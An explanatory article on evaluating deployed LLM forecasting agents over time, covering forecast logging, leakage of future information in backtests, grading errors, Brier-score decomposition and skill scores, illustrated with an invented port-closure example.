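# Evaluating deployed AI forecasting agents over months and years: performance drift, error rates and operators' trust

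## Forecasting agents in daily use and what can be measured about them

A forecasting agent is a computer system in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) searches for evidence, reasons about it and issues a probability or a number for something that nobody yet knows. The question may concern an election, a company's quarterly earnings or a ceasefire. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), limits the field to systems whose language model contributes to a prediction that someone can later check against the outcome by an explicit rule. A 70% chance that a particular port will reopen by 30 June qualifies, but a chatbot's essay on the outlook for shipping does not.

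This kind of forecasting used to be done only by people. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, call it judgmental forecasting to distinguish it from statistical forecasting, which uses tables of past numbers. Forecasters rely on judgment when the useful evidence is a news article or a scientific report. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades scoring people's judgmental forecasts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock first found that specialists did barely better than chance on political and economic questions, and later described a small group with real skill, the "superforecasters". They have become the usual human standard for judging AI forecasters.

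Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An agent answers in minutes, so an organisation can put questions to it every day and soon have hundreds of forecasts on file. The organisation then has to decide how far to believe the next one.

### One question on its way through an agent

Suppose a storm has closed a port and, on 1 June, a planner at a shipping company has a vessel due there at the end of the month. Diverting the vessel would cost $200,000, and letting it arrive at a closed port would cost $500,000. Keeping it on course is cheaper on average if the chance that the port stays closed is below 40%, so the planner needs to know whether the chance of reopening is above 60%. The planner asks a forecasting agent, "Will the port reopen by 30 June?"

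The wording combines an event and a date. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the London forecasting company Mantic, treats this as the standard form of a forecasting question. The next steps depend on the scaffold, the program that gives the language model its prompts, search tools and memory and combines its answers. The steps below follow the published design of the AIA Forecaster, which was built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The port and its numbers are invented.

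The agent begins by searching for news of the port. It finds a notice from the harbour master that mentions dredging, then looks for the dredging contractor's schedule. Each query depends on the results of the last one. Alur and colleagues compared this adaptive search with a fixed list of queries and with no search. The agent's Brier score (an error measure defined below, where lower is better) was 0.123 without search, 0.117 with fixed queries and 0.114 with adaptive ones. Earlier studies had found no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to cruder search methods and partly to prompts that already contained a market price, which reflects much of the news.

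The next step is reasoning. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for humans and bots, has published the prompt that its own bots use. In it, Metaculus asks the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes before giving a probability. Metaculus also reminds the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. For the port, the time left is 29 days and the status quo is a closed harbour. In the No scenario the dredging overruns, and in the Yes scenario the harbour master opens one channel early.

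One pass through these steps isn't enough, because a single run may miss a key document, use the wrong base rate (how often such events happen in general) or produce an odd answer by chance. So the scaffold launches several runs, each without access to the others' work. If five runs give probabilities of 0.38, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.71 for the port, their average is 0.59, just under the planner's threshold.

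A plain average of the runs is hard to improve on. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read all the runs and choose a number, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor, another agent that identifies where the runs disagree and searches again to resolve those points. Here the supervisor finds that the run at 0.38 relied on a repair estimate from before a second dredger arrived, and it raises the forecast to 0.64.

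The last step is a statistical adjustment. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5, so an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. They correct this with Platt scaling, which uses a fixed formula to move forecasts away from 0.5. In its simplest form, it turns the probability into odds, raises the odds to a power greater than one, and turns the result back into a probability. For example, a forecast of 0.64 has odds of 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 gives 2.37, which is a probability of 0.70.

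The planner sees "70%" and lets the ship sail. If the screen had shown the plain average of the same five runs, the planner would have sent the ship elsewhere. A small change in the scaffold can thus reverse a decision without the planner seeing any sign of the change.

Buyers don't seem able to judge an agent's accuracy from a list of its parts. Metaculus asked the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament how they had built them, and compared 33 features with the accuracy of about 40 bots. No feature had a statistically significant link to accuracy once the analysis allowed for the number of features tested. If anything, bots that pushed their forecasts towards the extremes did somewhat worse (a correlation of -0.30). The survey covered few bots, and they differed in many other ways, so it can't overturn Bridgewater's experiments, which switched parts on and off within one system. But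 it suggests that a part that helps one agent may do nothing for another.

### Who uses such systems, and how accurate they are

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's forecasting agent whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The agent took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources. An agent from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

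FutureSearch, Preseen, Mantic and Cassi AI are start-ups that specialise in forecasting. Bridgewater built its agent in-house, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered systems in public comparisons. Traders are the most visible users. One founder told Alexander that an agent had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared the start-up Samaya with Wall Street's earnings estimates, and Samaya beat them 40 times out of 50. Mantic wants a broader range of customers. UKTN (2025) described its goal as warning businesses and governments of disruptions, and gave the closing of the Strait of Hormuz as a sample question. Xu and colleagues also list weather, health, energy and operations as applications.

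On ordinary questions, the best agents now forecast about as well as the best humans. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put Metaculus's professionals ahead of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. Conditional questions (if the port stays shut, will the canal raise its fees?) are harder for the agents, and the experts Alexander consulted still placed them behind top superforecasters on such questions.

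### Scores, calibration and a forecast that is no help

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the port reopens on 24 June, the planner's forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the port stays shut, the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. An agent's Brier score is the average over many forecasts. Zero is perfect, and an agent that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

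Forecasters get their best expected score on this measure by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 0.7, and a worse score of 0.25 by exaggerating to 0.9.

Operators can expect considerable error from even the best forecasting agents. On ForecastBench's index, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised agents. A forecaster who gave the correct outcome a probability of 68.9% on every question would also score 68.9, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

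An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. A perfectly calibrated agent can still be useless, though people often treat calibration as the whole of forecasting quality. If 60 of 100 closed ports reopen in time, an agent that gives 60% for every port is perfectly calibrated. But 60% is exactly the planner's break-even point, so the forecasts don't help the planner choose between diverting a ship and waiting. Diverting all 100 ships costs $20 million, and so does waiting with all 100, because 40 of them get stuck.

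Another agent gives 90% for 60 of the ports, of which 54 reopen, and 15% for the other 40, of which 6 reopen. It is just as well calibrated, but a planner who follows it waits at the first group of ports, where six ships get stuck at a cost of $3 million, and diverts the other 40 ships for $8 million, for a total of $11 million. Calibration doesn't measure the difference between the two agents, but the Brier score does. It is 0.24 for the uniform forecasts and 0.105 for the varied ones. The uniform forecasts lack what statisticians call sharpness. Xu and colleagues state the usual aim, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

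### The people who receive the forecasts

The planner is the agent's operator, the person who receives the forecasts and decides what to do with them. Trust is the operator's belief about how reliable the agent is, and reliance is how far the operator's decisions follow its forecasts. Trust and reliance often go together, but a planner may doubt the agent and follow it anyway because the deadline leaves no time to do otherwise, or may believe the 70% and still divert the ship because nobody in the company would forgive a stranded one. Trust calibration is how closely trust and reliance match the agent's real reliability, from case to case and over time.

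In the July essay, Alexander argues that people will be slow to trust these systems, then reports their forecasts for a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause Alexander cares about. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander disregarded both forecasts, reasoning that the question was too unlike those on which the agents had proved themselves. This may be well-calibrated trust, since few such questions have been scored, or it may be reluctance to hear bad news, as Alexander partly admits. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a record of how the agents do on comparable questions.

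An operator's task is harder when an agent gives only a probability. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A planner, for example, could use the information that an outcome depends on one dredger. De Neufville also lists faults that a probability doesn't reveal: agents can't open some web pages that humans read easily, and they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. This overconfidence is the opposite of the hedging that Bridgewater's team corrected for, so operators can't assume they know whether their own agent is too confident or too cautious.

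### What an evaluation has to find out

Evaluating an agent in daily use means finding out whether the system is changing, how often and in what way it is wrong, and whether its operators know these things.

Drift here means any change over time in a system's performance or behaviour, for better or worse, whether it starts in the model, the scaffold or the world. It is hard to establish, even when results suggest it. Preseen's agent came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. By July, one of the company's bots, Preseen-Chestnut, was in fortieth place in the summer contest. The agent may have become worse, or the new questions may have suited it less, but with so few questions, bad luck could have produced much the same result.

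Counting failed forecasts is not enough to judge an agent, because three in ten forecasts made with 70% confidence should fail. The planner wants to know whether the actual rate is three in ten or five in ten, and whether the failures cluster in particular subjects, such as strikes. Operators' trust matters too, because an excellent agent saves no money if the planner ignores it, and the planner may lose a great deal by following a deteriorating one out of habit.

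The planner can't learn any of this from a one-time benchmark result, which describes one version of a system on one set of questions in one period. Such results go out of date quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model on ForecastBench, but nine months later the same institute announced likely parity. Even that comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, a weakness that the institute acknowledges and that *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, strongly criticizes. The choice of questions matters as much as the date. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on one version of ForecastBench and 0.126 on questions from busy prediction markets, and a shipping company's questions don't resemble either set very closely. A benchmark average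 also doesn't show whether the agent has changed since the test or which kinds of port question it gets wrong. Because the test doesn't involve a planner, it provides no information about whether the people who act on the forecasts trust them too much or too little.

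## Recording forecasts and deciding what came true

The planner needs a record of how the agent does on the company's own questions. Somebody has to write down each forecast when the agent issues it and add the outcome later. Errors in this record carry through to every score computed from it.

### What goes into the log

An entry for the port forecast of 1 June might look like this (the details are invented, like the port).

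| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and deadline | Will the port reopen by 30 June? |
| Resolution rule | Yes if the harbour master's website announces, by midnight on 30 June, that at least one channel is open to cargo ships; otherwise No; void if the website is offline that week |
| Time of forecast | 1 June, 09:14 |
| Probability | 0.70 (five runs: 0.38, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.71; average 0.59; after the supervisor 0.64) |
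| Version | Exact model release, prompts, search service, number of runs, final adjustment |
| Evidence | Text of every page retrieved, with the query and the time |
| What the operator saw | "70%", without an explanation |
| What the operator did | Kept the ship on course, 09:40 |

The resolution rule needs the most care. "Reopen" could mean one channel or the whole harbour. If the company waits until July to choose a meaning, whoever chooses will already know which one makes the agent right. So the company should lock the entry before the outcome is known. It can use a file that accepts additions but no edits, and send a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) to someone outside the team. It can then add corrections as new, dated entries.

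The evidence behind a forecast has to be logged when the forecast is made, because nobody can recover it later. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, every two days for two weeks. After the outcomes were known, they reran the queries for 60 of the questions, asking for pages from before the original search date. With one service, the new results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. When a scheduled collection ran late, Tao and colleagues marked it as missed rather than trying to reconstruct it, which is a good rule for a company's log too.

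The log should also record which search service the agent used, because in the same study, switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the scores of the four models compared on identical evidence spanned only 0.027.

The record ends with two more dates, the date the event happened and the date somebody resolved the question. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of prices on the prediction market Polymarket, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, because official resolution comes later. Suppose the harbour master opens a channel on 24 June and the company's grader resolves the question on the 28th. An agent that answers 99% on the 26th has read the news, but without both dates its answer would look like an excellent forecast.

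### Testing on past events

A log takes months to fill, so evaluators may instead backtest the agent on questions whose answers are already known. The agent is given a past date and is supposed to use only what people knew then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later information leaks in.

When an AI forecaster is tested on past questions, the fact that a question can already be graded sometimes reveals its answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. In a test run in 2025, however, the answer can only be no, because a yes couldn't have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping a question only if the tester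 could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test.

Writing the questions afterwards, from news reports, can reveal the answers. One dataset asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without any documents, and it picked the right one of four options up to 80% of the time. It could hardly have been forecasting, so the wording must have given the answers away.

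Search engines also leak later information. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page about that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even a perfect date filter wouldn't stop leaks through the ranking of results. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 brings up pages about American politics, because today's ranking reflects the events of January 6, 2021.

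*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is. The researchers ran date-limited Google searches for 393 resolved questions and fetched about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. In one 2016 article on North Korean missiles, the only leak was a "related articles" box that mentioned a December 2023 launch. On 93 questions with an answer-revealing page, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with leaky ones (lower is better). Those 93 are the worst cases, so the average inflation across all questions would be smaller.

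The language model may also have learned the outcome in training, and instructing it not to use that knowledge doesn't work reliably. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told models to ignore everything after a cutoff date and gave them the same economic statistics twice, changing only the current date stated in the prompt. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same forecasts both times, but none of the models tested did.

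A tester also can't rely on the stated end date of a model's training data. A common check compares scores on events before and after that date and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after training had ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still failed. Training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after training than about later ones, and the check can't distinguish this advantage from leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that forecasts and outcomes alone can never separate the two. The tester needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training ended before the events.

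Even a small leak of the outcome can improve a forecast's score disproportionately. If an honest forecast for an event that happened is 0.4, its Brier score is 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would give.

To keep out information from after the forecast date, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined date filters, a language model that screens each result, date limits on data tools and a block on pages that might carry the resolution. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the results that got through, and these came up in searches for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. Alur and colleagues found a similar rate, 1.65% of search results, and recalculated their scores twice, once without the affected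 questions and once with a forecast of 0.5 on each of them.

Backtests are still useful for choosing quickly between two designs, but an operator's own log gradually becomes a better test set. The evidence in the log dates from before the outcomes, so the operator can replay old questions through a new model, provided the model was released before those questions opened.

### Early resolution

The asymmetry in the Queen Elizabeth question also distorts live records. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by day 30?" Each event has a true chance of 20%, and the agent forecasts 20% every time, so no forecaster could do better. About 20 of the events will happen. If they are spread evenly over the month, six or seven questions will have resolved Yes by day 10. The others stay open because their events may still happen. Every resolved forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² =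 0.64, so the agent's average score on day 10 is 0.64.

The average score stays at 0.64 until day 30, when about 80 questions resolve No, each scoring (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The average then falls to (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04)/100 = 0.16. A dashboard would show a large improvement overnight, though the agent had not changed.

The error can also make forecasts look better than they are. If the true chances and the forecasts are all 80%, the early Yes resolutions score 0.04 each, and the final average is again 0.16. A company that switches to a new version on 1 June and compares it with the old one on 10 June may therefore conclude that the new version is better or worse, depending on whether its questions concern likely or unlikely events.

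Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated perfect forecaster and then looked for it in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 of the questions had resolved before deadlines that were still in the future. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a large shift from 1.7% of the questions, and a recently started log would have a far larger share of such questions.

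The remedy is for the company to group forecasts by the period in which the agent issued them and score each group only after every deadline in it has passed. Counting open questions as No in the meantime would also be wrong, because some will still resolve as Yes.

This delays scoring. June's 30-day forecasts can't be scored until 30 July, and its 90-day forecasts can't be scored until 28 September, by which time the company may be running a different model. Lehmann gives the extreme example of a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California from 2008, which nobody can judge properly until 2038. To reduce the delay, Lehmann prefers to collect forecasts spread over time. The planner could ask for the chance that the port reopens by 10 June, by 20 June and by 30 June, and score the first answers on 10 June, whether or not the port has reopened. This gives an early measure of short-range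 skill, but it doesn't triple the evidence, since all three answers depend on the same dredgers.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

When an agent forecasts hundreds of questions a week, another language model usually decides whether each event happened. Its mistakes distort the scores of the agent's confident forecasts the most.

Perfectly calibrated forecasts of 95% have an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. If the grader flips 3% of outcomes at random, the share recorded as Yes falls from 95% to 92.3%, and the expected score rises to 0.923 × 0.0025 + 0.077 × 0.9025, or about 0.072. The agent's score is then about 50% worse, and the agent looks overconfident. In general, flipping a fraction *e* of outcomes raises the expected score of a calibrated forecast of *p* by *e*(2*p* − 1)². At the same 3% error rate, the increase for a 60% forecast is only 0.0012.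 The same rate of grading errors therefore adds more to an agent's score as the agent becomes both sharper and more accurate.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its automated graders resolved 4.9% of questions incorrectly, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Three web-searching agents resolved 1,499 questions, and a fourth, built on a different model, settled the 8.7% on which they disagreed. An expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors: one false Yes, one false No, and two questions that the agents should have voided.

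Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, got much worse results. Three cheaper models resolved 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, and the best way of combining their votes was right 83.4% of the time. The models tended to fail on the same questions, so voting was only one percentage point more accurate than the best single model. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models with the right answer abandoned it when another model confidently gave a wrong one.

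The difference probably has as much to do with the questions as with the models. Bosse and colleagues had already discarded any question that an agent might struggle to resolve, and their agents could browse, whereas Kota's models read a fixed packet of up to ten search results. Even so, Bosse's agents had trouble establishing that something obscure had *not* happened. An American attack on Greenland would be so widely reported that finding no report would be good evidence against it, but a search that finds no report of five new names on a sanctions list proves very little. A company can avoid much of this problem by naming, in the resolution rule, one page that will show whether or not the event happened.

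Whichever grader it uses, the company should have a second person resolve a random sample of questions, seeing the question and the rule but not the forecast or the first verdict. The sample must be random because people tend to recheck forecasts that failed, which corrects errors that hurt the agent's score but misses those that helped it. In Bosse's study, careful checking took 13 minutes per question. At that rate, a sample of 100 takes about 22 hours and, as the range above shows, gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

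People can also resolve the questions on which the automated graders disagree. When Kota accepted only unanimous, high-confidence verdicts, they covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.87% of the time. Even if people resolved all the others correctly, about 1% of all recorded outcomes would be wrong. The log should record who or what resolved each question, since graders change over time too.

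### Missing forecasts, void questions and the choice of questions

Agents sometimes time out or return something unusable. Leaving these cases out makes an agent that fails mostly on hard questions look better than it is, while filling in 0.5 scores a crash as if it were a forecast. Murphy tested whether an agent forecast better if it kept structured notes on its evidence. On market questions, the agent using one model submitted an answer in 82.4% of cases with notes but only 6.2% without them. Failed runs defaulted to 0.5, and the notes seemed to help enormously. Murphy dropped the result because it mixed better forecasting with fewer crashes.

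The safest practice is to report coverage, the share of questions with a valid forecast, separately from accuracy. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026), a study of next-day market risk, allowed one retry under a narrow rule. It listed the nine dates out of 865 that still had no valid score and left them blank, for a coverage of 98.96%. A company that needs a single figure can add a second score that replaces each missing forecast with a fixed fallback. With a fallback of 0.5, an agent that has a Brier score of 0.10 when it answers and fails on 10% of questions gets 0.115. If failures double, it gets 0.13, and the coverage figure shows that the problem is in the software rather than the forecasts.

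The log should also keep every void question with the reason it was voided, and the resolution rule should state the grounds for voiding from the start. Otherwise, someone could easily discard an embarrassing forecast by calling its question ambiguous. Bosse's expert would have voided three of the 100 questions, one of them because a government shutdown had stopped the data. The historical rate on Metaculus is about 8%.

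Operators also shape the record by choosing what to ask. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. An agent's score will improve if a planner starts asking many such questions, and get worse if the planner consults it only when experts disagree. Some operators ask again until they like the answer, and if the log keeps only the last attempt, the record reflects the operator's preferences as much as the agent's forecasting.

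Logging every attempt deals with the repeated asking. For the other problems, the company can run a standing set of questions on a fixed schedule, whether or not anybody needs the answers that day, and score them separately from the questions operators choose. The standing set shows change more clearly, but the operators' questions still matter because decisions about ships and money depend on the answers.

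### Forecasts that change the outcome

Rerouting the planner's ship has no effect on the dredging, but it can affect whether the cargo arrives more than a week late. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance of that delay, the planner diverts the ship to another port, and the cargo arrives on time. The forecast scores 0.64, which is very poor, even though the warning was useful. If people always act on an agent's warnings, its scores could get worse as its forecasting improves.

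Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example in which no forecast can be right. If the forecaster puts the chance of many infections above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few infections. If the forecast is one half or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each case, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Publishing these two forecasts doesn't make either false.

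The planner can do the same by asking how likely a delay is if the ship stays on course and how likely if it is diverted. The log then has to record which course the planner took, because only the forecast for that course can be checked. If the planner never diverts, nobody finds out whether the agent is right about diversions, and an agent trained on its scores could make wild claims about them without hurting its score. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't in general rely on such conditional forecasts to pick the best action, and Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get accurate ones by choosing at random and giving every action some chance.

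No company will randomize a decision that could lose it $500,000. A milder version is a random holdout, in which the system logs every forecast but hides some, say 5%, from the operator. The hidden forecasts can't influence the outcome, so comparing those cases with the other 95% shows what difference the forecasts make. At 40 forecasts a week, this yields about 100 held-out cases a year. Companies will be most willing to do this where a wrong decision costs little, and the results may not carry over to decisions where mistakes are expensive. Xu and colleagues still count feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the field's unsolved problems.

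## Error rates: scoring the forecasts and breaking the error down

Once the log includes outcomes, the planner can calculate the agent's error rate. For probability forecasts, "error rate" could mean the share of forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, the average squared error (the Brier score), the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, or the share of decisions that turned out badly.

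An agent can score well on accuracy and badly on the Brier score. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put 25 geopolitical questions to four language models. GPT-4.1 chose the right answer 88% of the time, more often than the other three, yet it had the worst Brier score, 0.40. GPT-5 was right 84% of the time and scored 0.14.

Part of this gap must come from the scoring. A forecast on the right side of 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25, so a model that is right 88% of the time can't have a mean squared error above 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The models had to give an answer and a separate "confidence" figure. In one published example, "No" with 0.34 seems to mean a 34% chance of Yes, while in another, "No" with 0.85 means near-certainty of No. Scoring the second answer as an 85% chance of Yes makes a good forecast look terrible. The log therefore has to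 record which event each probability refers to.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy whose agent kept structured notes) split the Brier score into three parts. To calculate them, we first group the forecasts by stated probability. Suppose the agent has made ten port forecasts.

| Stated chance of reopening | Ports | Reopened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
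| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The first part, uncertainty, depends only on the questions. Five of the ten ports reopened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. A forecaster who gave the overall frequency, 50%, for every port would also score 0.25.

The second part is calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The gap is 0.1 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.01.

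The third part measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the overall frequency. Each group's frequency is 0.3 away from the overall 0.5, and squaring that difference gives 0.09. Murphy called this part "resolution", which is easy to confuse with deciding a question's outcome. "Separation" is a clearer name, because this part measures how well the agent separates likely events from unlikely ones.

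The Brier score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus separation, or 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. Scoring the ten forecasts one by one gives the same result. The formula is exact when all forecasts in a group are equal and approximate when a group covers a range, such as 80 to 90%.

The parts need different fixes. Anyone can remove the calibration error by reading the agent's 90% as 80% and its 30% as 20%, which improves the score to 0.16. *Forecast verification using information and noise*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, points out that this kind of relabelling doesn't improve separation. To improve separation, the agent needs better evidence or better reasoning. The same paper notes that weather forecasters don't routinely use these decompositions, even though the common scores mix calibration and separation together.

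Small groups make calibration look worse than it is. With five ports in each group, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated agent an average calibration error of about 0.03, three times what this agent shows, so its ten forecasts are no evidence that it is miscalibrated. The problem shrinks slowly as forecasts accumulate. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) simulated agents that each made about 350 forecasts, and sorted each agent's forecasts into ten groups. The simulated language-model agents had calibration errors between 0.005 and 0.012, while chance alone would produce roughly 0.006.

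Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also give a short proof of how much error is unavoidable. If an event has a true chance *q* and the agent says *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The agent can reduce only the first term. A forecaster who knows that the chance is exactly 80% still has an expected score of 0.16. How much error is unavoidable depends on the evidence available, though. Somebody with the dredging contractor's private schedule might divide the five "80%" ports into four near-certainties and one with almost no chance.

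### Misses and false alarms

The planner keeps a ship on course when the chance of reopening is above 60%. With the ten forecasts above, five ships sail on and five divert. One of the five that sail on reaches a closed port, which is a miss because the planner did not act on a closure that happened. One of the five diversions is unnecessary, which is a false alarm.

The stranded ship cost $500,000 and the diversions cost $1 million, for a total of $1.5 million. With perfect foresight, the planner would have spent $1 million to divert only the five ships bound for closed ports. The miss therefore added $300,000 and the false alarm added $200,000. The agent was still worth having, because diverting every ship would have cost $2 million.

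Miss and false alarm rates mean little without their denominators. In the earlier example of 100 ports, the better agent's forecasts led to six misses and six false alarms. The misses are 15% of the 40 closures. The false alarms are 10% of the 60 reopenings but 15% of the 40 diversions, so a supplier could quote either figure as the "false alarm rate".

The same forecasting error can be harmless to one operator and expensive to another. Correcting the agent's 90% to 80% and its 30% to 20% wouldn't change any of the planner's decisions. But suppose another company can divert its ships for $75,000 each and also loses $500,000 on a stranded one. It should divert whenever the chance of closure exceeds 15%. It believes the 90%, which implies a 10% chance of closure, so it sends all five ships in that group and loses $500,000 on one of them. Diverting all five would have cost $375,000.

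The Brier score in effect averages such losses over all possible thresholds, weighting each equally. A company with one threshold should care more about its own losses at that threshold. But those losses change only when a forecast crosses the threshold, so they are a poor way to notice that an agent has become slightly worse. It makes sense to track the Brier score as well.

### Skill scores, and what an average hides

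A Brier score of 0.17 may be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. The skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast on the same questions. It is one minus the ratio of the agent's Brier score to the reference's. The ten port forecasts have a skill score of 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32 when the reference forecast is the overall frequency. A skill score of zero means the agent did as well as the reference, and a negative score means it did worse.

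Whether a model appears to have skill can depend on the reference forecast. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six older models only the text of about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions, without any search. The smallest, a Qwen model, had a Brier score of 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50% but worse than the 0.216 from giving every question the observed frequency of Yes. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11 to 15% relative to the observed-frequency forecast.

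Even a well-chosen skill score can hide where an agent fails. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets. Each model made forecasts at five points in each market's life, with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models didn't see the market price, which served as the reference. The table shows the skill of three of the models with search.

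| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | +0.085 | −0.132 |
| 25% of the way | +0.059 | −0.095 | −0.401 |
| 50% of the way | −0.136 | −0.344 | −0.955 |
| 75% of the way | −0.165 | −0.595 | −1.018 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | −0.960 | −1.334 |
| All five together | −0.068 | −0.252 | −0.615 |

Claude's score in the last row is slightly worse than the market's, but Claude was better than the market early on and much worse at the end. Its skill was +0.301 when the price was within ten points of 50%, and −0.692 when the price was above 90% or below 10%. By subject, its skill ranged from +0.294 on sports to −0.609 on financial markets.

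Part of the sharp late drop in skill comes from how skill is calculated. The agent's Brier score is divided by the market's, which is usually very small just before closing because prices are then close to the outcome. If the market scored 0.03 at that point (an invented figure), a skill of −0.829 would mean that Claude scored 0.055, which is 0.025 worse. The same gap against a market score of 0.20 would give a skill of only −0.125. It helps operators to look at the difference in Brier scores as well as the ratio.

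Web search improved every model's overall skill but lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and stage. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it. Headlines can mislead a model, as Karkar and Chopra saw when one correctly answered No on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then switched to Yes after reading headlines that called such tariffs likely.

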